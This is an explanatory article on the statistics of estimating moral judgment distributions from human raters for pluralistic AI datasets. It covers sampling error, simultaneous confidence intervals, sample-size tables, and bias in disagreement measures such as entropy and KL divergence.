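# How many human raters are needed to estimate a moral judgment distribution

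## What is being estimated, and from whom

A moral judgment distribution is the share of a population that would give each possible answer to a question about right and wrong. Researchers estimate it by asking some of those people and counting their answers. Suppose they ask five people whether it is acceptable for a mother to read her sixteen-year-old son's private messages because she suspects he is buying drugs. Three say it is acceptable, one says it is unacceptable and one is unsure. The researchers then have to infer from these five answers how everyone else in the population would answer.

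Five answers provide rather little information about how moral judgments are distributed in a population. For example, three of five raters might find an act acceptable, with one rater choosing each of the other two answers. If 80% of the population finds the act acceptable and the rest divides evenly between the other answers, a random draw of five people gives this result about one time in ten. If only 40% finds it acceptable, with 30% for each of the other answers, the same result is slightly more likely. The five answers are therefore about as consistent with broad agreement as with no majority.

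This matters to anyone building a pluralistic value dataset, which keeps the spread of people's value judgments instead of reducing them to one label. Developers use such data to train AI models and to check whether the models' answers reflect the range of human opinion.

An *item* is one case that a researcher asks people to judge, such as the case of the mother. A *rater* is a person who judges an item, though many papers use "annotator" or "respondent". K is the number of raters per item, and N is the number of items. A dataset of 1,000 dilemmas with five judgments each has N = 1,000 and K = 5, so only five of its 5,000 judgments are about the mother's case.

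The *target population* is the group whose opinion the dataset should describe, such as adults in Brazil or the users of one chatbot. The designer has to name it before recruiting anyone, because the same five people may represent one group well but not another. A distribution over three possible answers is *ternary*, and in this sample the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. *Sampling error* is the difference between those shares and the population's that comes only from asking some people rather than everyone. With five raters, it commonly reaches twenty percentage points on a single answer.

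### The trouble with the third answer

The third answer is harder to interpret than "acceptable" or "unacceptable", because dataset makers word it differently and raters use it for different things. "Unsure" means the rater has not made up her mind. A rater who answers "it depends" may have a settled view that varies with the details, for example that it is fine for a mother to read her son's messages if she asked him first, but wrong if she reads them every week. "Neither" can mean that both sides have equal weight, or that the matter is a family's private business and not a moral question.

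Middle answers may also be less stable. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) describes an FBI study in which 72 forensic examiners rejudged items they had seen before. They repeated 90% of their exclusions (findings that two samples come from different sources) but only 68% of their "inconclusive" answers. They repeated their reasons for answering "inconclusive" even less often, between 21% and 51% of the time depending on the reason. These percentages don't apply to moral raters, who, unlike forensic examiners, are not looking for a correct answer, but a single middle label can probably cover several states of mind in moral ratings too.

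Coding choices can hide the difference. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) places "maybe" halfway between "no" and "yes" on a scale of offensiveness, which is sensible if "maybe" means mildly offensive but misleading if it means "I can't tell". Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, analysed a collection of Reddit posts that had been coded more carefully. Raters could mark a post as "thin morality", separately from "non-moral", when it carried a weak moral signal that fitted no specific category.

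Pooling answer options does no harm when the only aim is to learn what share of people condemns an act. For most other aims, it is safer to offer the options separately and merge them during analysis, because pooled answers can't be separated later. However, each extra option leaves fewer of the K raters per option on average.

### Four sources of a split vote

The five raters may have split because one of them puts a teenager's privacy above a parent's worry and the others don't. Pluralistic datasets are meant to record this kind of moral disagreement.

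They may also have imagined different situations when reading the same sentence. One rater might picture a mother with good evidence and another a mother who snoops out of habit, and the two might agree completely if the text made clear which she was. Falk and Lapesa give a real example, a tweet telling Donald Trump what respect and integrity mean, which two raters labeled as care and one as fairness. They then tested how well features of a text, such as its complexity, emotional tone or irony, predict the amount of disagreement about it. These features explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement in a set of arguments, 10% in Reddit posts and 18% in tweets. Wording could matter more than these figures suggest, because sentence counts and sentiment scores are crude measures of ambiguity, and where only a few people judged each text, the disagreement score depends partly on chance.

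Ratings also vary because some raters click through without reading, and some who read properly would answer differently a week later. To test whether answers change over time, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) put the same controversial scenarios to the same participants repeatedly.

The result also depends on who happened to be asked. Another five people from the same population might have split 5 to 0 to 0.

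If K rises from five to five hundred, sampling error is the only one of these sources that is sure to shrink. Real disagreement remains, as it should. Misreadings also remain. If a fifth of the population misunderstands the item, about a hundred of the five hundred raters will too. The share of careless answers approaches its rate in the population. If one rater in ten clicks at random, a sample of five may well include none of them, but a sample of five hundred will include about fifty, and their clicks will pull the shares toward an even split.

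A low agreement score does not identify the source of the disagreement. Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, point out that it can reflect a subjective task, unsuitable guidelines or unsuitable raters. Ambiguity calls for rewriting the item and carelessness calls for attention checks, but researchers can detect instability only by asking the same person again.

### Where three to five raters came from

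Estimating a distribution takes much more data than estimating a single label. Suppose 90% of the population finds one item acceptable and 60% finds another acceptable. Both items have the same *plurality answer*, the answer with the largest share, so a dataset of single labels records them identically, while a dataset of distributions has to distinguish them. With five raters, the 90% item gets four or more "acceptable" answers about nine times in ten, but the 60% item also does about one time in three. With three raters, an answer's share can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%.

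The habit of using three to five raters developed on questions with right answers. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, asked whether untrained workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, could replace experts. They collected ten labels per item on five language tasks. In one, workers gave 7,000 ratings of the emotions in 100 news headlines, for a total of two dollars. The researchers averaged the ratings of larger and larger groups of workers until the average agreed with the experts as well as a single expert did. This took four workers on average. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven, surprise took nine, and ten were not enough for fear. On a simpler task, picking the sense of the word "president" in 177 passages, the majority vote differed from the answer key once, and in that case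 the key was wrong.

Snow and colleagues never recommended three to five raters as a rule, and their own range of two to nine is an argument against having one. Still, "about four, and nearly free" could easily have become custom. The number was passed on without its condition, which was that expert opinion set the standard. A worker who differed from the experts therefore counted as noise for averaging to remove. Majority voting, as Inel and colleagues note, likewise assumes that each item has only one correct interpretation. No expert holds the right answer about the mother and the messages, and averaging away the raters who differ would remove the disagreement that a distribution is meant to keep.

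Newer work gives other reasons for using three raters. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a study of tools that score synthetic speech, used three linguists as the practical minimum for a stable estimate of Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends at least three people, and preferably more, for testing whether a language model can replace human raters, because two people give no sense of a consensus. Both reasons are fair for their purpose, but neither concerns the share of raters who give each answer to a single item. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* still dropped items with fewer than three raters from one dataset to have "reliable empirical annotation distributions".

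### Current practice

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on current practice. It covers 2,667 rating tasks in 1,603 papers on natural language processing, the computer analysis of text, from 2018 to 2025. Authors stated the number of raters per item for 69% of tasks in 2018–2021 and for 63% in 2022–2025. A language model extracted this information from the papers. For the number of raters per item, it matched human-checked answers in only 69% of test cases, about as often as two human readers matched each other, so the decline may be partly extraction error.

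Authors reported keeping disagreement as a distribution for only eleven of about 1,900 tasks (0.4% in the earlier period and 0.6% in the later one). The true figure may be somewhat higher, because roughly three quarters of tasks fell under "no procedure for resolving disagreement", a category that covers plain averaging, single raters and answers left as they were. Authors also rarely described the raters. In the later period, they gave raters' ages for 7% of tasks and political orientation for 0.7%.

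Kunilovskaya and colleagues do not give a typical K, but widely used datasets suggest one. The three in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* average about four, five and eleven raters per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) treat the truth about a subjective item as a distribution. They looked for data with enough answers per item to show its shape but knew of none, so they had to assume a shape and simulate the missing raters. They concluded that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many comparisons between AI models.

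### A moral example, and what more raters cannot fix

*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) contains 38,000 exchanges in which a chatbot replies to an open question. Three workers considered each exchange. Each worker wrote a moral rule that bore on the reply, then marked whether the reply agreed with that rule, disagreed with it, or did neither. For measuring opinion, each exchange therefore gives three items with one rater each, rather than one item with K = 3. In one exchange, a chatbot says that it smokes marijuana to relax. The reply conflicts with the rule "Breaking the law is wrong" and fits the rule "It's okay to try recreational drugs", so one worker could record "disagree" and another "agree" without differing about anything. Three new workers labeled the same rule only in a later check.

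The design works well for Ziems and colleagues' purpose, which was to describe the moral assumptions in chatbots' replies. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reused the corpus to test whether models can follow different moral priorities. For each moral value, such as care or fairness, Adams and colleagues counted "agree" as +1, "disagree" as −1 and "neither" as 0, then added up the three workers' answers. They took "neither" to mean either neutral or not relevant, and a rule that did not involve the value also scored 0. One "agree", one "disagree" and one "neither" therefore give the same total as three "neither" answers. Adams and colleagues intended conflicting answers to cancel, which is defensible for a single score per reply, but it hides disagreement that a record of opinion should show.

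Recruiting more workers would not have changed whose opinions were being estimated. The 186 workers all lived in the United States and had passed a test on moral concepts, and only a quarter leaned conservative. Ziems and colleagues deserve credit for publishing these details, which they note are missing from other popular moral datasets. Recruiting 18,600 people through the same channel would give a very precise estimate of the views of such workers, but it would bring the estimate no closer to the views of Americans in general, or anyone else. Weighting the answers to match the population can close part of the gap, but only for groups that the sample contains.

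In the same corpus, workers estimated what percentage of people worldwide would agree with their rule, choosing among five bands from under 1% to over 99%. Adding workers would make the average of these American guesses more stable, but the average still would not measure what people worldwide think.

The same holds for a badly worded item. If a researcher asks whether it is "acceptable and wise" for the mother to read the messages, a thousand raters will fix the shares to within a few points, but the researcher won't know which of the two words they were answering. A handful of raters who explain their answers would reveal the problem for much less money. *Beyond Naturalness* ran a similar pilot on 50 samples and revised the guidelines after the raters discussed their disagreements. For a moral dataset, the revisions should stop once raters understand the item in the same way, even if they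 still disagree about the mother.

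## Sampling error when there are three possible answers

Of all the reasons why five answers may misrepresent a population, sampling error is the only one that a researcher can calculate before recruiting anyone. The usual tool is the *multinomial model*, which treats answers like draws from an urn with balls of three colours. Each rater is a random member of the target population and answers independently of the others. Every rater therefore has the same chance p₁ of answering "acceptable", p₂ of answering "unacceptable" and p₃ of answering "unsure". The chance that K raters give these answers a, b and c times is

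K! / (a! b! c!) × p₁ᵃ × p₂ᵇ × p₃ᶜ

The fraction counts the orders in which the answers could arrive. Three "acceptable", one "unacceptable" and one "unsure" can arrive in 20 orders. If the population is split 80/10/10, each order has a probability of 0.8³ × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.5%, so the probability of getting these five answers in any order is about 10%. This is the one-in-ten figure given earlier for the mother who reads her son's messages.

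The error in a single share is usually measured by its *standard error*, √(p(1 − p)/K), where p is the population's share and K is the number of raters. For a share of 60%, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five raters, 11 with twenty, 5 with a hundred and 2 with five hundred. Because K is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many raters. The error is largest when the share is 50% and shrinks as the share approaches 0 or 100%. Brenden (2013), in *Evaluation of Sampling Requirements to Answer Management Questions*, used the same formula to work out how many salmon to collect from Lake Michigan to learn which hatcheries they came from.

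The three errors also depend on each other, because the shares must add up to 100%. If a sample contains too many people who approve, it must contain too few who give the other two answers. The covariance between two observed shares, which measures how they vary together, is −pᵢpⱼ/K. The minus sign will matter when estimating which of two answers leads. The observed shares are still correct on average, even with three raters, but a quantity calculated from them, such as entropy, may not be.

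These calculations assume random, independent raters, which few datasets have. Volunteers on a crowd-work site are not a random sample of adults, and a few people who judge the whole dataset bring the same habits to every item. As *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes* explains, most textbook methods give an effective sample size, which the planner must then multiply by a factor that accounts for the actual design. The numbers below are therefore usually minimums.

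### Why three intervals must be wider than one

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the sample by a method that captures the population's share in 95% of samples. An item with three possible answers needs three intervals, one for each answer. If each interval misses the population's share 5% of the time, the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 15%.

Opinion polls often print a single margin of error, calculated for a share of 50%, and readers apply it to every answer. Fitzpatrick and Scott (1987) showed in *Quick Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multinomial Proportions* that using a 95% margin this way guarantees only about 90% confidence that all the intervals contain the true shares. Confidence falls no further because shares other than 50% need a smaller margin than the one printed.

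Goodman (1965), in *On Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multinomial Proportions*, restored the overall 95% confidence level by dividing the permitted 5% risk of error equally among the intervals. With three answers, each interval may miss in only 1.67% of samples, so the chance that any of them misses is at most 5%, however the errors depend on each other. Each interval must therefore extend about 2.39 standard errors to each side, 22% more than the 1.96 needed for a single 95% interval.

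Goodman proposed this method to improve on the intervals that Quesenberry and Hurst had published the year before. They had sorted 870 failed machines by ten modes of failure and accepted a 10% risk of error, but their intervals were so wide that the actual risk was below 0.2%. Goodman's intervals were about a third narrower. For moral judgments with three answers, the choice between the two methods hardly matters, because the older one uses 2.45 standard errors and Goodman's uses 2.39.

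In the mother's case, where five raters split three, one and one, Goodman's method gives intervals of 18 to 91% for "acceptable" and 3 to 69% for each of the other two answers. Two thirds of the population might condemn her, or nine in ten might approve. If a hundred raters had split in the same proportions, the intervals would be 48 to 71% for "acceptable" and 12 to 31% for each of the others. That would show that "acceptable" is the most common answer in the population, but not that a majority would choose it.

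The intervals reach their stated 95% coverage only as samples grow large. *Exact confidence coefficients of simultaneous confidence intervals for multinomial proportions* (2008) notes that their exact coverage at a fixed sample size had been unknown, and proposes a way to calculate it. Sison and Glaz (1995) tested several methods by simulation in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals and Sample Size Determination for Multinomial Proportions*. For 467 crimes sorted by day of the week, Goodman's seven intervals all contained the true proportions in 93.5% of samples, close to the 95% target. For 250 observations spread over fifty categories, all fifty intervals did so in only 11% of samples.

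The method works well with three answers, a much easier case than fifty, unless an answer's share is close to zero. With five raters and a population that divides 80/10/10, all three intervals contain the true shares about 98% of the time. If the population divides 97/1.5/1.5, this drops to 86%, because a single rater who gives one of the rare answers puts the lower limit for that answer at 2.7%, above its true share.

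### How many raters for a chosen margin

Someone planning a dataset doesn't know the shares yet, so it is safest to plan for the population that would need the most raters. Thompson did this in *Sample Size for Estimating Multinomial Proportions* (1987). Every observed share must fall within a margin d of the population's share in at least 95% of samples. For any population, the normal (bell-shaped) curve gives the chance that each share misses by more than d. The sum of the three chances is an upper limit on the chance that any share misses, and K must be large enough to keep that sum at or below 5%.

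The hardest population, Thompson found, always divides evenly among some number m of the answers, while nobody chooses the rest. Each of the m shares then gets an equal part of the 5% risk. If z is the number of standard errors that corresponds to that part, the margin must equal z standard errors:

d = z × √((1/m)(1 − 1/m)/K), so K = z² × (1/m)(1 − 1/m)/d²

It remains to try different values of m.

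| Answers that share the population evenly | Share of each | z | K × d² | Raters for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.24 | 1.256 | 503 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 2.39 | 1.274 | 510 |
| 4 | 25% | 2.50 | 1.170 | 468 |

With equal shares, the margin of error is z times the standard error of each share. Adding answers raises z, because the allowed risk of error is divided among more of them, but lowers the standard error, because each share moves further below one half. At 95% confidence, the margin for a given number of raters is largest with three answers, so three equal shares are the worst case and K ≈ 1.274/d². Brenden reprints Thompson's table, which gives the same result, 510 raters for a margin of five points. At 99% confidence, the worst case is an even split between two answers, which requires 788 raters for the same margin.

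With 510 raters, the chances of missing each of the three shares by more than five points add up to 5.0% for equal thirds, 4.8% for a 50/50/0 split, 4.7% for 40/40/20, 3.1% for 60/20/20 and 0.5% for 80/10/10. A planner who is confident that an item will produce broad agreement could therefore use fewer raters, but it is hard to be confident of that before anyone has answered.

The next table compares Thompson's numbers with two alternatives. One covers only a single share. The other uses Goodman's multiplier and, to be cautious, allows for a share of 50%.

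| Margin | One share only | All three shares, Thompson's worst case | All three shares, Goodman's multiplier with a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 385 | 510 | 574 |
| 10 points | 97 | 128 | 144 |
| 15 points | 43 | 57 | 64 |
| 20 points | 25 | 32 | 36 |

Estimating all three shares within the margin of error takes about a third more raters than estimating one. The numbers in the last column are higher still because they are calculated as if each of the three shares were one half, which is impossible. Using equal thirds in Goodman's formula instead gives Thompson's numbers.

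Even Thompson's numbers are slightly too high. His method adds up each share's probability of falling outside the margin of error, so it counts a sample twice when two shares do. This happens fairly often, because one share can only be too large if another is too small. Counting those samples once lowers the requirement for equal thirds from 510 to about 490. *On Sample Size and Quick Simultaneous Confidence Interval Estimations for Multinomial* (1998) builds a sample-size method on this negative correlation between shares. Sison and Glaz got a much larger reduction in their crime example, where their method needed 750 observations and Goodman's needed 946, but that example had seven categories. With three answers there is less to gain, and the simple formula is good enough.

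A small target population lowers the requirement further. If the dataset is meant to describe the 300 employees of one hospital, about 190 of them give the same precision as 510 people drawn from a whole country, because the sample then includes most of the target population. Once a population reaches the tens of thousands, its size makes almost no difference.

A margin of five points takes 510 raters per item, about a hundred times the five that many datasets use, or 510,000 judgments for a thousand items. Even a margin of twenty points, which is too wide to distinguish a minority of 40% from a majority of 60%, takes 32 raters per item. For K = 5, the formula gives a margin of 50 points. The normal approximation is inaccurate for so small a sample, but a more accurate method still wouldn't give a precise estimate from five answers.

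### The average error over all three answers

A margin of error bounds the error in nearly all samples, but many users of a dataset care more about the average error, especially if they will combine results over hundreds of items. A convenient measure of error is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. If a sample divides 60/20/20 and the population 80/10/10, the distance is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2, which means one fifth of the sample would have to change their answers to match the population.

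When an error follows the normal curve, its average size, ignoring the sign, is √(2/π) or about 0.80 standard errors. Halving this and adding up the three answers gives the expected distance between the sample and the population:

0.40 × (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₂(1 − p₂)) + √(p₃(1 − p₃))) / √K

| Raters per item | Population 33/33/33 | Population 60/20/20 | Population 80/10/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
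| 10 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Whether such an error is large depends on the differences the dataset ought to show. For example, a population that divides 90/5/5 and one that divides 60/20/20 are 0.30 apart. With five raters, the average error on the 60/20/20 split alone is 0.23, most of that distance. Fifty raters reduce it to 0.07. The first few raters bring the largest gains: going from 5 to 20 removes about half the error, while going from 50 to 100 removes only 0.02.

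The formula is only approximate at the smallest K. For three equal shares, it gives 0.25 with five raters, where the exact value is 0.26, and 0.33 with three raters, where the exact value is 0.30. The formula does worse when nearly everyone agrees. For a population split 98/1/1 and five raters, it gives 0.06, but the true average is below 0.04.

*Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) restates a bound by Berend and Kontorovich that gives a guaranteed limit on the expected distance. When every share is at least 1/K, the expected distance is at most the sum of the square roots of the shares, divided by 2√K. For equal thirds, this limit is 0.39 with five raters and 0.09 with a hundred, about 50% above the approximation in both cases. The bound is therefore too cautious for setting a budget, but it confirms that the error falls with the square root of K.

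That rate depends on having few possible answers. In *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ₁ Loss*, Han, Jiao and Weissman (2014) studied distributions where the number of possible answers may grow with the sample, which is closer to what happens when raters answer in their own words. If the only restriction is a limit on entropy, the worst-case error of the observed shares is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the sample size. Going from 100 to 10,000 raters would then halve the error, whereas with three fixed answers it would cut the error to a tenth. Free-text answers can reveal why people judge as they do, but estimating shares from them takes many more raters.

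### Missing a minority view

A dataset meant to preserve disagreement should at least record that a minority view exists. If a share p of the population holds a view, the chance that K raters include nobody who holds it is (1 − p)ᴷ. Setting this to 5% and solving for K gives the number of raters needed for a 95% chance of including at least one person who holds the view.

| Share who hold the view | Chance that 5 raters miss it | Raters for a 95% chance of hearing it |
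|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

If a dataset has a thousand items with five raters each, and a tenth of the population holds a particular view on each item, then about 590 items will have no rater who holds that view. Dividing three by the share of people who hold a view gives a good first estimate of the last column.

*Two Measures for Sample Size Determination*, by Eichenberger, Hulliger and Potterat, addresses the same problem in planning the Swiss Population Survey. The survey's users found it hard to say what precision they needed, but they could say which small groups they cared about. In a community of 10,000 people, a sample of 28 has a 5% chance of including nobody from a group of 1,014, which agrees with the table.

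Hearing a view once is a weak standard, however. With 29 raters, a 10% view comes from exactly one person about 15% of the time, and a single odd answer may be an entry error. A 95% chance of hearing the view at least twice requires 46 raters. Eichenberger and colleagues prefer to require that the group's share be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, so that the sample rarely misses the group or shows it at more than about twice its true size. This takes 35 raters for a 10% view and 73 for a 5% view.

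### Why five identical answers do not show consensus

All five raters may find it acceptable for the mother to read the messages even when the population is divided. If only 70% of the population finds it acceptable, there is still a 17% chance that all five raters will, and the item will look like consensus by luck.

The textbook interval, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, fails here. The observed share is 100%, so the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/5) = 0 and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If one of the five disagrees, it runs from 45% to 115%. The interval is based on the normal curve, which is symmetrical and has no limits, but an observed share near 0 or 100% can err much further in one direction than in the other. Eichenberger and colleagues consider the normal curve usable for planning if the sample would contain more than one member of the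 group on average, which means more than ten raters for a 10% share and more than twenty for a 5% share. They note that intervals calculated from the sample are less reliable than those based on a known share.

Brenden lists several alternatives, including the exact interval of Clopper and Pearson. At 95% confidence, this interval excludes a population share only if the observed result, or one more extreme in the same direction, would have a probability of 2.5% or less under that share. If a share p of the population would answer "acceptable", five raters out of five give that answer with probability p⁵, which is 2.5% when p is about 48%. The interval therefore runs from 48% to 100%, so five identical answers don't establish a majority at that level of confidence.

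A Bayesian calculation expresses the same uncertainty in a form that many people find easier to use. It starts from an assumption about which population shares are plausible and updates it using the answers. If every combination of three shares was equally plausible beforehand, then after five identical answers, the share of the population that would give that answer has an expected value of 75% and a 95% probability of lying between 42% and 96%. The probability that this share exceeds 90% is only 15%. A different starting assumption would change these figures, quite noticeably when there are only five answers.

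Claiming consensus with more confidence requires more raters who all agree. The calculation is the same as for the chance of missing a minority view. If at least 10% of the population disagreed, 29 raters would be unanimous at most 5% of the time, so 29 identical answers are good evidence that fewer than 10% disagree. If consensus only requires that fewer than 20% disagree, 14 identical answers are enough.

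### Picking the wrong plurality answer

Some users need only the plurality answer. This is easier than estimating every share, provided that the leading answer is well ahead.

Suppose 45% of a population find an act acceptable, 35% find it unacceptable and 20% are unsure. If ties are broken at random, "acceptable" comes first in about 49% of samples of three raters and 52% of samples of five. A single random rater would give that answer 45% of the time, so adding four raters improves the result by only seven percentage points. A dataset that uses majority votes of three or five raters would record the wrong answer for about half of such items.

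To find the number of raters needed for 95%, consider the gap between the two leading shares in the sample. Its standard error is

√((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/K)

which is √(0.79/K) in this case. The true gap of 0.10 must be at least 1.645 standard errors for the observed gap to have the right sign 95% of the time, so K must be about 1.645² × 0.79/0.10², or 214. The third answer is too far behind to matter at that size. Fifty raters give about a 78% chance of finding the right answer and a hundred give 87%. A planner who treated the two shares as independent would arrive at only 129, because an extra rater for one answer is also a rater lost to its rival, and this makes the gap more variable.

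The number of raters needed to identify the most common answer depends mostly on the gap between the two largest shares. About 25 raters are enough when the shares are 60, 30 and 10%, but about 5,300 are needed when they are 40, 38 and 22%.

Since nobody knows the gap in advance, the planner has to decide how small a lead is worth detecting. *A Single-sample multiple-decision procedure for selecting the multinomial event* (Bachhofer, Elmaghraby and Morse, 1957) shows how to turn that decision into a sample size. The planner specifies a ratio between the largest and second-largest shares and a required chance of correctly identifying the most common answer. The procedure then gives a number of raters that meets the requirement whenever the true ratio is at least as large as the one specified. In the example, the ratio is 45 to 35, or about 1.3. At that ratio, the leading answer is hardest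 to identify when the other two are tied, with shares of roughly 39, 30.5 and 30.5%, because either of them could come out ahead in the sample. Identifying the leading answer 95% of the time then takes about 330 raters.

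## Measuring how much people disagree

Many users of a moral dataset care more about how divided people are than about which answer is most common. They may want to find the most contested dilemmas, or to learn whether people disagree more about lying than about privacy. To measure disagreement, they reduce the three answer shares to one number per item. Unlike the shares, this number is often biased when estimated from a sample, and small samples usually make people look more united than they are.

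### Pairwise disagreement

Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two randomly chosen people answer an item differently. Two people both give answer i with probability pᵢ², so

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃²)

D is zero when everyone agrees and 0.67 when three answers are equally common. Five raters split three, one and one on the case of the mother who reads her son's messages, so the observed shares give D = 1 − (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.56.

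This plain estimate is too low on average. It equals the chance that two answers drawn from the sample with replacement differ. Both draws pick the same rater with probability 1/K, and a rater never disagrees with herself, so the estimate averages D × (K − 1)/K. Algebra gives the same result, because the square of an observed share averages pᵢ² plus the share's sampling variance, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K, and the three variances add up to D/K, the average shortfall.

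The shortfall is 33% with three raters, 20% with five and 5% with twenty. Multiplying by K/(K − 1) removes it exactly, whatever share of the population gives each answer. The corrected score for the mother's case is 0.56 × 5/4 = 0.70. Counting pairs gives the same answer, since five raters form ten pairs and seven of them disagree. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measures of agreement, gives the formula for the share of pairs that agree. The corrected disagreement is one minus that share.

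The correction matters most when datasets differ in K. Suppose the true disagreement is 0.56 in two sets of items, one with five raters per item and the other with fifty. The uncorrected estimates average 0.45 and 0.55, so the second set would wrongly appear more controversial.

Two raters per item are enough for an unbiased estimate of how often two people disagree. Each item scores either 0 or 1, which is too coarse to be useful for that item alone. But if a different random pair judges each of 1,000 items, the average score has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

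### Entropy

Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

With natural logarithms its unit is the *nat*, and its maximum for three answers is ln 3, or 1.10. Sampling error lowers it on average because the curve −p ln p bends downward, so errors in one direction cost more than equal errors in the other direction gain. The second derivative of the curve is −1/p. Half of that times the sampling variance p(1 − p)/K gives an average loss of (1 − p)/(2K) for each answer, and adding up m answers gives

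bias ≈ −(m − 1)/(2K)

For three answers this is −1/K nats. With five raters it is −0.2, or 18% of the maximum.

The approximation is fairly accurate for divided populations but poor near consensus. If the population splits 80/10/10, its entropy is 0.64, while samples of five raters have an average entropy of 0.43, which is 0.21 too low. For a 98/1/1 split, the sample average is only 0.06 too low.

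The usual remedy, the *Miller-Madow correction*, adds (m − 1)/(2K) to the estimate, where m is the number of different answers that appeared in the sample. In the mother's case all three appeared, so the estimate rises from 0.95 to 1.15, which is higher than the maximum possible with three answers. The correction can also be too small when nobody in the sample gave one of the answers. After five identical answers m is 1, so the estimate stays at zero even if three people in ten would have disagreed. In an 80/10/10 population, five raters leave at least one answer unused 85% of the time, and on average the correction removes only about two fifths of the bias. Always setting m to 3 would add 0.2 nats to every unanimous item, including those on which the whole population agrees.

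For small K, pairwise disagreement is a better measure than entropy because its bias can be removed exactly. The average of any estimate calculated from K answers is a polynomial in the population's shares. Pairwise disagreement is also a polynomial, since it contains only squares of the shares, but entropy contains logarithms, so no formula can remove its bias entirely.

### Ranking items by disagreement

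Correcting the bias doesn't change the ranking of items that have the same number of raters. With five raters per item, the correction multiplies every score by 1.25, which also makes the scores vary 25% more from sample to sample.

Five raters with three possible answers can produce only five corrected scores: 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Suppose the population divides 60/20/20 on each of a thousand items, making them all equally controversial. About 78 items will appear unanimous, and about 202 will get the highest score. It would be a mistake to publish those 202 as the most contested dilemmas, because the items' scores differ only by chance.

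The next table shows how often measured disagreement in a sample is higher for a 60/20/20 item than for an item with less true disagreement. True disagreement is 0.56 for the 60/20/20 item, 0.47 for 70/15/15 and 0.34 for 80/10/10. Ties count as half, and the figures for twenty or more raters use the normal approximation.

| Raters per item | Standard error for the 60/20/20 item | Ranked above 80/10/10 | Ranked above 70/15/15 |
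|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 74% | 61% |
| 20 | 0.09 | 92% | 74% |
| 50 | 0.06 | 99% | 85% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 99.9% | 93% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Five raters can therefore help a little to find items worth a closer look, but new raters should check the selection, because items at the top of a noisy ranking are partly there by chance.

### What a zero does to KL divergence

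Researchers often compare a predicted distribution with the observed one by *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose a model predicts 80% "acceptable", 10% "unacceptable" and 10% "unsure", and of five raters four answer "acceptable", one "unacceptable" and none "unsure". With the prediction as P and the sample as Q, the term for "unsure" is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0), which makes the divergence infinite. Even if the prediction is exactly right, the divergence is infinite for 85% of samples of five raters, 23% of samples of twenty and 1% of samples of fifty.

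Putting the sample first avoids most infinite scores, because an answer that nobody gave adds nothing to the score. The score becomes infinite only if the prediction assigns zero probability to an answer that somebody gave.

Another way to avoid an infinite divergence is *smoothing*, which adds a small constant to each count before calculating the shares. Adding one turns counts of 4, 1 and 0 into 5, 2 and 1, and the divergence in the example becomes 0.08. The same answers give 0.32 if the constant is 0.01, and 0.55 if it is 0.001. Smoothing also pulls every item toward an even split. With one added to each count, five identical answers become 75/12.5/12.5, which has a pairwise disagreement of 0.41. The 75% matches the earlier Bayesian estimate, but without an interval, readers can't see how uncertain it is. Researchers who use smoothing should publish the constant and keep it the same across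 comparisons. Total variation distance needs no smoothing, since zeros never make it infinite.

### Two camps or a spread of opinion

Pairwise disagreement and entropy ignore the order of the answers. A split of five "acceptable" and five "unsure" gets the same score as a split of five "acceptable" and five "unacceptable", though only the second looks like two opposing camps. Measures of polarization use the order, so they make sense only if the middle answer lies between the other two, which is not always the case.

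Pavlopoulos and Likas (2024), in *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language*, proposed the *normalized distance from unimodality* (nDFU), which uses a bar chart of the answers in order. If opinion has a single peak, the bars never rise as you move away from the highest one. nDFU is the largest rise from one bar to the next in that direction, divided by the height of the highest bar.

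If five of ten raters answer "acceptable", one "unsure" and four "unacceptable", the counts fall from a high of 5 to 1 and then rise by 3 to 4. Dividing that rise by the highest count gives an nDFU of 3/5 = 0.6. If one rater moves from "unacceptable" to "unsure", the split is 5/2/3 and nDFU falls to 0.2. If two move, the split is 5/3/2 and nDFU is 0 because there is no second peak.

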